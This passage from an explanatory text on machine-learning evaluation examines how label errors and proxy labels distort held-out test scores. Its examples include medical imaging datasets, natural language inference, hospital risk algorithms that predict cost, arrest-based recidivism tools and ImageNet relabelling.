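The score can be too high if the labelling errors mostly go in one direction. Among the scanned documents that Larson and Leach reviewed, for example, most of the pages wrongly labelled "letter" were memos. Another example is MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and hand X-rays. Radiologists marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" without a shared definition of either word. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 cases and found that the radiologists had marked 92% of the cases with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team said that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

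Most cases of joint disease were therefore still labelled "abnormal". But the radiologists who applied the age convention presumably did so mostly for mild wear, so a model could learn that mild wear is normal and be scored as correct on test images labelled the same way. Whether this is an error depends on what the model is meant to detect. A surgeon looking for injuries might prefer "normal for age", while a researcher studying arthritis would not.

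Three radiologists voted on the labels of 207 MURA test cases. Voting corrects most individual slips, but it cannot correct for a convention that all three follow.

### Errors made by a rule or another model

A labelling program makes the same mistake every time it processes the same wording. The word "emphysema" usually means a lung disease, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin. Oakden-Rayner found that 86% of the ChestX-ray14 images labelled "emphysema" showed the skin condition, almost certainly because the program did not distinguish the two terms. The conditions look different on an X-ray, and most of the labelled images show the wrong one, so a model can easily learn the error. It would still score well on test images from the same collection, because their labels contain the same error, and Oakden-Rayner warns that models may therefore "fail silently".

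Programs can also misread negation. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that CheXpert's program labelled "pneumonia" although the radiologist had found no sign of it. This error is harder for an image model to learn, because clear lungs look much the same however the radiologist phrased the report.

Other errors come from what the radiologist left out of the report. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, compared the automatic labels for 2,160 studies in MIMIC-CXR with radiologists' readings of the images. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, but the automatic labels had recorded only 14. In 95% of the missed cases the original report did not mention heart size, and in 5% it explicitly ruled out enlargement. Two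 labelling programs gave identical results for this finding, so comparing them would not have revealed these errors.

That figure of 14 in 1,080 almost certainly exaggerates the problem for the whole collection, because the researchers matched studies with and without enlarged hearts, and 1,998 of the 2,160 carried the label "No Finding". Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues also found better, though still modest, agreement for fluid around the lungs. For a simple choice between normal and abnormal, *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* reports close agreement between automatic labels and an expert panel, with a kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This is hard to reconcile with the 433 disagreements in the 1,000 X-rays described earlier, although most of those studies had at least one finding in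 the report, so they were probably harder cases.

It is less clear that a model can learn these omissions than in the case of emphysema. A radiologist may leave out a finding because everyone already knows about it, or because the referring doctor asked about something else, and neither reason is visible in the image. If many omissions have these causes, they would act like random errors and make the held-out score too low.

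There is some evidence that models trained on report labels can score better against image labels than against report labels. In 650 studies from Cambridge hospitals, Fytas and colleagues found that 59% of the abnormalities radiologists saw in the images were negative in the report labels, and 40% of those positive in the report labels were negative in the image labels. The models they tested, many trained on report labels, still did slightly better against the image labels. For consolidation, the average AUC was 0.77 against image labels and 0.71 against report labels. *Development of image-based decision support systems* found the same pattern for a model trained on information from reports, which scored 84.8% against image labels and 80.9% against report labels.

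Part of the difference in the Cambridge study may come from the scoring. Fytas and colleagues left out uncertain labels, and the image readers had marked "uncertain" about three times as often, so the image-based test probably contained fewer difficult cases. Still, the results suggest that a shared labelling process doesn't always inflate the score. Report labels can contain both learnable errors, such as those in the emphysema labels, which raise the held-out score, and unlearnable errors, which lower it.

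Labels can also come from another model instead of a rule. MAMA-MIA is a public collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 cancer patients, with each tumour outlined once by an expert radiologist and once by a neural network. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found that the automatic outlines were worse for younger patients, although age explained only about 1% of the variation in quality. They then trained new networks on equal numbers of younger, middle-aged and older patients. The Dice scores below measure the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

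| Trained on | Scored against | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | Expert outlines | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert outlines | Automatic outlines | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Automatic outlines | Expert outlines | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Training on the automatic outlines widened the true age gap by 66%. Performance fell about twice as much for younger patients as for older ones, so the network had learned at least some of the bias. For a network trained on expert outlines, scoring against the automatic outlines overstated the age gap by 40%, an effect Parikh and colleagues call a "biased ruler".

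Parikh and colleagues do not report the most common arrangement, in which both the training and test outlines come from the automatic system. We expect the age gap to look smaller than 0.066 in that case, because the network would tend to repeat the flaws in the test outlines, but these figures don't show by how much. The 40% overstatement applies to a model that has not learned the automatic system's errors, so it shouldn't be read as the usual effect of automatic test labels.

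Pooling data can also hide such a flaw. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025) examined the same automatic outlines and found differences by ethnicity as well as age. The ethnic differences at individual hospitals could disappear when the researchers combined the hospitals' data.

### Annotator habits

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build the best-known datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis to fit (*HypoNLI*, 2020). For example, given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," a worker asked to write something it implied wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock."

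Someone who writes hundreds of these sentences will probably develop shortcuts, such as replacing a specific detail with a vaguer one to write an implied sentence, or adding "not" to write a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), tested for such habits by training a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which, on six of ten datasets, models given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label.

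The man-made pattern is in the sentences, so this is not strictly label error, and every label could be correct. Measured accuracy would then equal true accuracy on the test items, but it would be weak evidence of whether the model can compare two sentences, because the test hypotheses contain the same shortcuts as the training hypotheses.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a harder dataset, in which people wrote hypotheses to fool an existing model. Models that saw only the hypothesis did poorly on it, so the shortcuts had become less useful. But the gain from reading the premise nearly disappeared in the third round of data collection, where a model trained on the new data scored 43.0% with both sentences and 41.5% with the hypothesis alone.

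Holding out annotators as well as items is a more direct test. Geva, Goldberg and Berant did this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), using three language datasets in which a few workers had written most of the examples. Models often did worse on examples from annotators absent from the training data. They also did better when given the annotator's identity as an input, and could identify the most productive annotators from their writing. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples.

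Medical datasets can depend on a few annotators as well. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023) describes a chest X-ray collection in which three radiologists marked 95% of the findings, with unclear rules and overlapping definitions. A random split of such a collection would put those radiologists' labelling habits into both the training and test sets.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

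To predict which patients have a serious infection, developers often take the label from a laboratory test. But doctors do not test everyone. Many developers record untested patients as negative, because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for the rest. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the term disparate censorship when testing rates differ between groups of patients. If the rates differ even among patients with the same risk, one group is undertested.

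Let $T$ be 1 for a tested patient and 0 otherwise. With a perfect test, the recorded label is $\tilde{Y} = Y^* \cdot T$, so an untested patient always gets a 0. If the patient's recorded characteristics $x$ capture everything that links testing with illness, then for a patient in group $a$

$$P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid x, a) = P(T=1 \mid x, a)\; P(Y^*=1 \mid x).$$

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have an infection in each of two groups. If doctors test 90% of one group and 50% of the other, and untested patients are labelled healthy, the labels will show infection rates of 18% and 10%. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn those two rates. It will appear perfectly calibrated on a held-out set from the same hospital, and whenever it classifies an infected but untested patient as healthy, the prediction will count as correct.

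Testing two groups at different rates does not always make a model worse for one than the other. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens studied this with simulated patients whose true illness they knew. If the groups had the same characteristics and risks, undertesting one produced no gap in performance, because the model could not tell them apart. When one group was at higher risk, undertesting that group widened the gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group left a difference in AUC of at most 0.01, because that group had fewer cases to miss.

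In real hospitals, testing rates differ fairly little between similar Black and White patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compares Black and White emergency patients matched by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At a Boston hospital, 63.0% of White patients and 61.3% of Black patients had a complete blood count. For blood cultures, which help diagnose infections, the figures were 10.3% and 9.5%. Black patients were more likely than White patients (19.3% against 17.2%) to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage. A hospital in Michigan showed similar differences. The study could not establish which patients should have been tested.

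The difference in how often patients had blood cultures would, by the formula above, lower the recorded infection rate of Black patients by about 8% relative to that of White patients at equal risk. The larger concern may be that around nine in ten patients in both groups had no culture. If developers define infection by a positive culture, most of the negative labels in both the training and test sets belong to patients who are only assumed to be uninfected.

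Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a correction that replaces the automatic zeros with estimates learned from tested patients. It assumes that the recorded characteristics include everything relevant to the illness, and it can learn nothing about the kinds of patients doctors never test.

### Contested judgements settled by majority vote

If three of five raters call an online comment offensive, a majority vote stores the same label as if all five had agreed. The vote removes disagreement caused by carelessness. But people who use a dialect may understand a phrase differently from people who do not, and then the vote consistently records the opinion of whichever group supplied more raters.

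Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. When the researchers told raters a tweet's likely dialect, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that at least some of the original ratings came from misunderstandings.

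A model can recognise a dialect from the text, and a random split gives the training and test sets ratings from the same pool of people. The model will therefore score higher on the test set if it repeats the majority's misunderstanding, much as happened in the tweet experiment by Li and colleagues.

Gordon and colleagues, in their 2021 paper *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, changed the scoring instead of the labels. They estimated how consistently each annotator would answer if asked the same question again, to separate settled opinions from carelessness. Then they compared each prediction with each annotator's settled opinion instead of the majority label. On a task of detecting toxic comments, this lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.73.

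Relabelling could not bring the adjusted figure up to 1, because no single answer can match the opinions of annotators who disagree with each other. The gap between 0.95 and 0.73 therefore roughly measures how much disagreement the majority vote removed from the test, not the label error rate. The method also treats every annotator's stable opinion as equally valid, which seems right for "would this offend you?" but wrong for a diagnosis.

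### Cases at the boundary

A model can learn a false association from correct labels. Perspective, a system from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates how toxic online comments are. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, it did well on its test data, and the team audited the raters' labels for accuracy. Users still found that it flagged harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. A second audit showed that most training comments with such terms were correctly labelled toxic, so the model had too few harmless examples to learn that the terms themselves are neutral.

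This flaw comes from which comments the team collected. It could exist even if every label were correct, so neither relabelling nor a better rating guide would help. But as with a learnable label error, testing on a random split won't reveal it, because the test set will have the same shortage of harmless comments.

The collapsed-lung (pneumothorax) labels in ChestX-ray14 are harder to judge as right or wrong. In Oakden-Rayner's sample, 80% of the images with this label showed a chest drain, the treatment for the condition, and often no other sign of a collapsed lung. He accepted 90% of the labels overall but only 60% of those without a drain. A patient with a drain technically has a collapsed lung, so a label can be right for the patient even when the image shows only the treatment. A model could score well on the test set by detecting drains, yet miss the untreated patients who need help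 most.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, can look like label error or conceal it. Rafferty and Rajan trained models on one public X-ray collection and tested them on others. A model trained on ChestX-ray14 had an F1 score (which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct) of 0.76 on its own collection and 0.29 on MIMIC-CXR, where it classified nearly every image as positive. Different patients, scanners or label definitions could all contribute to this drop, so it does not show that the original labels were wrong.

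A good score at a second hospital doesn't show that the labels were right. MIMIC-CXR comes from Boston and CheXpert from California, but the same program labelled both. Training a model on one and testing it on the other changes the patients and scanners but keeps the program's mistakes.

A model can learn even an isolated labelling error if the dataset contains near-duplicate images. In ChestX-ray14, 43% of patients have more than one X-ray, and these patients account for 84% of the images. Some are intensive-care patients whose images are nearly identical from one day to the next. If developers split the data by image instead of by patient, a model can recognise a patient in the test set and repeat the label it memorised. If a labelling error recurs across that patient's images, for instance because each day's report repeats the last, the test will count the repeated error as correct. Splitting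 by patient prevents this, but has no effect on an error that the labelling program makes for every patient.

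## Proxy labels: when the recorded outcome is not the one that matters

A **proxy label** is a recorded quantity that stands in for a target that is hard to measure. Suppose a developer wants a model to find the sickest patients and uses the cost of each patient's care last year, taken from a hospital's accounts, as the label. Even if an auditor checked every figure against the invoices and found it correct to the dollar, the labels would still be a poor record of who is ill.

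When the label is in dollars but the outcome that matters is illness, we can't count wrong labels as we can with clerical errors, because dollars and illness are different quantities. We can instead check whether people with the same recorded or predicted label are equally ill, and whether their level of illness differs between groups.

### Two kinds of mismatch

Li and colleagues define label bias as a mismatch between label and target that differs between groups, and distinguish several ways it can arise. In a "construct gap", the dataset records a different concept from the one that matters, such as cost instead of medical need or grades instead of a student's success. In "label measurement bias", the dataset records the right concept but measures it less accurately for some people. Their example is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. In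 a study they cite, the device missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

The two problems need different remedies. A better oximeter would fix the readings, but more careful bookkeeping would not help a model that uses cost to represent need. The two problems can also occur together. For example, promotion is not the same as skill, and the managers who decide on promotions may be biased.

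Nobody can identify a construct gap from the label column alone, because the same spending figures would be a suitable label for a model that forecasts next year's budget.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

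The researchers had the software's scores and the patients' later records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, all of them insured. The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The software prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile.

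The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

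Both sets of results can be true because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. A simple comparison of average costs would have hidden this, because Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions and cost 12% more overall than White patients. The study could not establish the reasons for the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, work and child care as possible obstacles to seeing a doctor, along with distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

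To estimate how much this changed who was selected, they simulated a selection with no health gap. They repeatedly swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better label alone would probably not achieve that, because the swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available when a model makes its predictions. The researchers' experiments with other labels give a more realistic idea of what changing the label can do. They trained three models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, another "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of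 active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of test patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

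The three models look similar by the usual measures, with no outcome varying by more than 4.4 percentage points between them, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one model to another.

Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised their share to 26.9%.

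### Why a held-out test on cost would have passed it

Suppose the developers of such a tool had followed standard practice:

1. They label each patient with the next year's cost and split the patients at random. Any pattern of lower spending on Black patients is now in both the training and test sets.
2. They train the model, which learns which kinds of patients generate high bills. Leaving out race doesn't prevent this, because past spending and other inputs reflect the same pattern.
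3. They compare predicted with actual costs for the test patients. The two agree closely, so the model passes.
4. They repeat the comparison separately for Black and White patients, which is more than many developers would do. At equal scores the costs are about equal, so the model passes again.

Each of these checks is a sound test of cost prediction, but a better measure of need would do worse on them. If a model gave the same score to equally ill patients, the Black patients with that score would cost about $1,800 less than the White patients. The developers would see the model overestimating Black patients' costs and might well lower those patients' scores to correct it. In the experiments above, the model trained on chronic conditions captured 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost, so a team choosing by held-out cost would have rejected it.

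Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional evaluation of either predictive or construct validity. That seems right for predictive validity, but it seems to underrate evaluations of construct validity, which test whether a measurement captures the intended concept. Evaluators who named need as that concept would have had to compare the scores with some other sign of illness, which is roughly what Obermeyer and colleagues did.

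A held-out test on a proxy can also mislead developers about which inputs to use. To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version of the same hospital data. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) used it to train two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. Extra inputs normally improve the prediction of the label, so a developer who looked only at how well the models predicted cost on held-out data would tend to choose the larger one.

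### What followed

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training procedure but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

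The improvement is large, but the evaluation was no longer fully independent of the training label, because the new label included a measure of health and the researchers also scored the result by one. The figure does not show how much the change helped with aspects of need that neither measure captures.

In October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the Impact Pro algorithm. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to two federal agencies and five large health care companies to ask how they were dealing with bias in such tools, as Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

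When the study came out, UnitedHealth said the research confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company added that the score was only one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important. The model did predict cost well, which is why a held-out test would have found no fault. The point about doctors is weaker, because their decisions did little to change the share of Black patients in the programme.

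### Is cost a legitimate target?

An insurer might object that the label was not a proxy, because cost is what it cares about. That objection is correct for some purposes. If a company wants to know how much money to set aside for next year, cost is the target, and the algorithm predicted it well. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice of label reasonable, since one aim of the programme is to reduce spending.

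The hospital was using the score to decide who would get extra care, and the algorithm's stated goal was to identify complex health needs. Even an insurer interested only in savings should probably not choose total cost as the label, because care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on things like primary care. The insurer should therefore look at avoidable cost. On that measure, the model trained on chronic conditions did almost as well as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%). The model trained on avoidable cost did better than both and selected about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model.

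Avoidable cost is also an imperfect target, because a patient can be very ill or very expensive without the programme being able to help. Ideally, a health system would predict how much each patient would benefit, which requires comparing outcomes with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is therefore itself a proxy for benefit, and the study did not test how good a proxy it is.

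### A formal account of biased proxies

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give conditions under which a model can look fair on a proxy and be unfair on the target. They mostly use a criterion called sufficiency, which requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome whatever their group. If $h$ is the model's score and $A$ the group, then for an outcome $Y$ it requires

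$$E[Y \mid h, A=a] = E[Y \mid h] \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

The cost algorithm came close to meeting this condition when $Y$ was cost but not when $Y$ was the number of chronic conditions.

Whether a proxy is biased depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. Illness leads to spending, so cost comes after need. Mhasawade and colleagues call a proxy of this kind unbiased if, among people with the same value of the target, it does not depend on group:

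$$\tilde{Y} \perp A \mid Y^*.$$

Other proxies come before the target, such as high blood pressure used to represent a later stroke. The condition is then reversed, and people with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of stroke regardless of their group ($Y^* \perp A \mid \tilde{Y}$).

A simple case shows why an excellent model of a biased proxy will be unfair on the target. Suppose hospitals spend an average of $c_a$ dollars per unit of need on patients in group $a$, whatever else is in their records. The best possible prediction of cost for a patient with record $x$ is

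$$h(x,a) = E[\tilde{Y} \mid x,a] = c_a\, E[Y^* \mid x,a],$$

so among patients in group $a$ with a score of $s$, the average need is $s/c_a$. If hospitals spend $2,000 per unit of need on White patients and $1,500 on Black patients, a score of $6,000 corresponds to 3 units of need for a White patient and 4 for a Black patient. A programme with a cut-off at $6,000 is then requiring Black patients to be a third sicker. Improving the model cannot help, because $h$ is already the best possible predictor of cost. In more complicated cases the same conclusion needs an extra assumption, that the different effects of group membership do not happen to cancel out.

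Attempts to make a model fairer can therefore backfire if developers measure fairness on the proxy. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model on the synthetic hospital data to predict cost without using race. Unlike the commercial algorithm, it had a visible gap in cost, with White patients costing more than Black patients at the same score. The researchers then added race as an input, as a developer might reasonably do. This made costs equal at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

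### What a second proxy can show

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had another outcome to compare with the scores. Mhasawade and colleagues explain when such a comparison is informative.

Suppose the second proxy comes after the target and depends on group only through the target, as a blood test might depend on race only through illness. If the groups were equally ill at equal scores, their blood results would also be the same. So if blood results differ between groups at equal scores, illness must differ too.

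The reverse inference is weaker. If the blood test is very noisy, a real difference in need may not show up in it. In a simulation with 10,000 artificial cases, Mhasawade and colleagues tested a biased model against two unbiased proxies, and the noisier one showed a smaller gap. A failure on an unbiased proxy of this kind is therefore good evidence of unfairness, while a pass may just mean that the proxy is poor. (For a proxy that comes before the target, it is the pass that carries over without further assumptions.)

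All of this depends on knowing which proxy is unbiased. When cost and chronic conditions disagree, we cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which is biased. Mhasawade and colleagues treat chronic conditions as the unbiased proxy, and they leave open how to identify a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) discusses this problem for diabetes, where people without insurance may need more severe symptoms before they receive a diagnosis. Everyone in the hospital study was insured, but Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) even though they were sicker. If doctors missed more of their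 illnesses as a result, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

The error may not have run in that direction, since Black patients also had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which gave them more chances to be diagnosed. The laboratory results are stronger evidence because, although someone has to order a blood sugar test, the reading doesn't depend on a doctor's decision to record a disease. Those results agree with the count of conditions, so the main finding looks secure. The exact figure of 46.5% is less certain because the count gives every chronic condition the same weight.

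*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools, proposes three requirements for a second measure of need. The measure must not be a function of the training label or of the inputs used to build it, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. The count of chronic conditions meets the last requirement only partly, since the algorithm's inputs include diagnoses from the year before. Laboratory results meet it more fully, because the commercial algorithm used only insurance claims. The framework's software prints a warning if a user supplies the training label as the measure of need.

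Replacing cost with chronic conditions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because doctors may miss illnesses more often in some groups than in others. Comparing candidate labels need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three labels using 1,024 records, about 3% of the available data, and reported that this was enough to pick the least biased. But such a comparison can only include outcomes that someone has recorded.

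### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Courts and prisons use risk assessment tools to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Developers train most of these tools on arrests, because records show whether the police arrested the person again. This is a construct gap, because an arrest is an action by the police rather than by the person being assessed. One could also call it biased measurement, by treating arrests as a crude count of offences. On either view, arrest is an unbiased proxy for offending only if people who commit the same offences are equally likely to be arrested whatever their group.

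There is good evidence against this for minor offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. They also cite a study in which the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after researchers used mobile phone movements to adjust for how many drivers were speeding.

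Many researchers have therefore preferred arrests for violent crime, where the police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and smaller for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

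Geography explains much of the gap. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but they could not determine the cause from their data. The records also include only crimes that the police knew about.

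If these figures are representative, a tool trained on violent arrests would tend to underestimate reoffending by Black people relative to White people, while a tool trained on drug arrests would do the opposite. An "any arrest" label combines the two, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger. The type of crime may matter more than race. Only about a quarter of the reported rapes led to an arrest, so a tool that predicts arrest could badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders of any race.

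Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how a proxy label affects the choice of inputs. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences, so we might expect that person to commit fewer in future. But the police are also more likely to catch that person again. Adding neighbourhood to the model then improves its prediction of arrest but worsens its prediction of crime. More generally, they prove that developers should leave out an input that has a linear effect on the prediction if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with the label in one direction and the target in the other.

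They illustrated this with 25,918 felony cases from one American county. The data recorded rearrests but not offending, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Whenever they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, a model using only age and past arrests predicted offending better than one that also used location. When they assumed a strong enough effect in the opposite direction, adding location improved the predictions. These results follow fairly directly from the assumptions, but the rearrest data were the same throughout, so anyone choosing between the models with a held-out test on rearrests would have picked the same one in every case.

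Changing the label involves trade-offs here too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a choice between plentiful data on arrests for any offence and scarcer but more meaningful data on arrests for violence. Convictions are another option. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, notes that a conviction, unlike an arrest, has gone through a court. But convictions leave out offenders the police never caught, so they inherit much of the bias in arrests. The study also warns that tools trained on rearrests can create a feedback loop, because unequal arrest rates affect the predictions, which can affect later decisions.

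In medicine, researchers can check a proxy such as medical bills against blood tests. For speeding, they found a similar check in phone data. Most other crimes have no such independent record, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues think estimating the true rate of offending may be impossible.

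## What relabelling has found in widely used test sets

Labels on photographs of everyday objects are much easier to check than records of crime, because anyone can look at the picture again. Several teams have rechecked ImageNet's labels this way. The most used version of ImageNet sorts images into 1,000 classes, and researchers normally use its 50,000 validation images as the held-out test set.

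### How ImageNet got its labels

Each ImageNet label is the search term that workers confirmed for the image. Suppose a search for "barbershop" returned a photograph that also shows a television, a vase and a clock. If workers confirm "barbershop", it becomes the image's only label. If the same photograph had turned up in a search for "vase", they would probably have confirmed "vase". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label typically depends on the search query and often doesn't name the most prominent object.

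Tsipras and colleagues drew attention in 2020 to a second weakness of this procedure, which is that workers judged one suggested label without weighing it against the alternatives. A worker who knows little about snakes will confirm "Saharan horned viper" for a photograph of a sidewinder, because the two species look nearly identical. Asking ten workers removes careless answers but does little about this error, since all ten see the same suggestion. (Volkov and colleagues settled one such case by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.)

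The training images went through the same process, so the two sets share these errors.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set. They used a group of models to generate several candidate classes for each image, and human raters accepted or rejected each one. Under the resulting labels, known as ReaL, a model is correct if it names any class the raters accepted. If an image shows a vase in a barbershop, for example, both classes can count as correct. The labels can't include an object that none of the models identified.

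Collecting new images does not replace relabelling. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure for their 2019 test set, so each image again came with a single suggested label that had been confirmed. Volkov and colleagues therefore expect the new images to have the same structural problems as the originals, at a similar rate.

### Relabelling all 50,000 images

Volkov and colleagues made new labels from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, and gave each one groups of related classes so that easily confused classes would come up together. Before labelling, the annotators looked through the images of each class, wrote a working definition and sometimes renamed the class. They then drew a box around every object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes, with suggestions from two models shown alongside the image.

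Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators then found objects only a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels began to depend on how hard each person had looked. The team changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. Other questions also came up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a television seen in a mirror counts. The team concluded that they had been wrong to assume good guidelines and trained staff would get the labels right in one pass. Annotators are now reviewing the images again with the final rules, though the team expects only minor changes.

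| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the same as the old label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the old label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, different from the old label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, none of them the old label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

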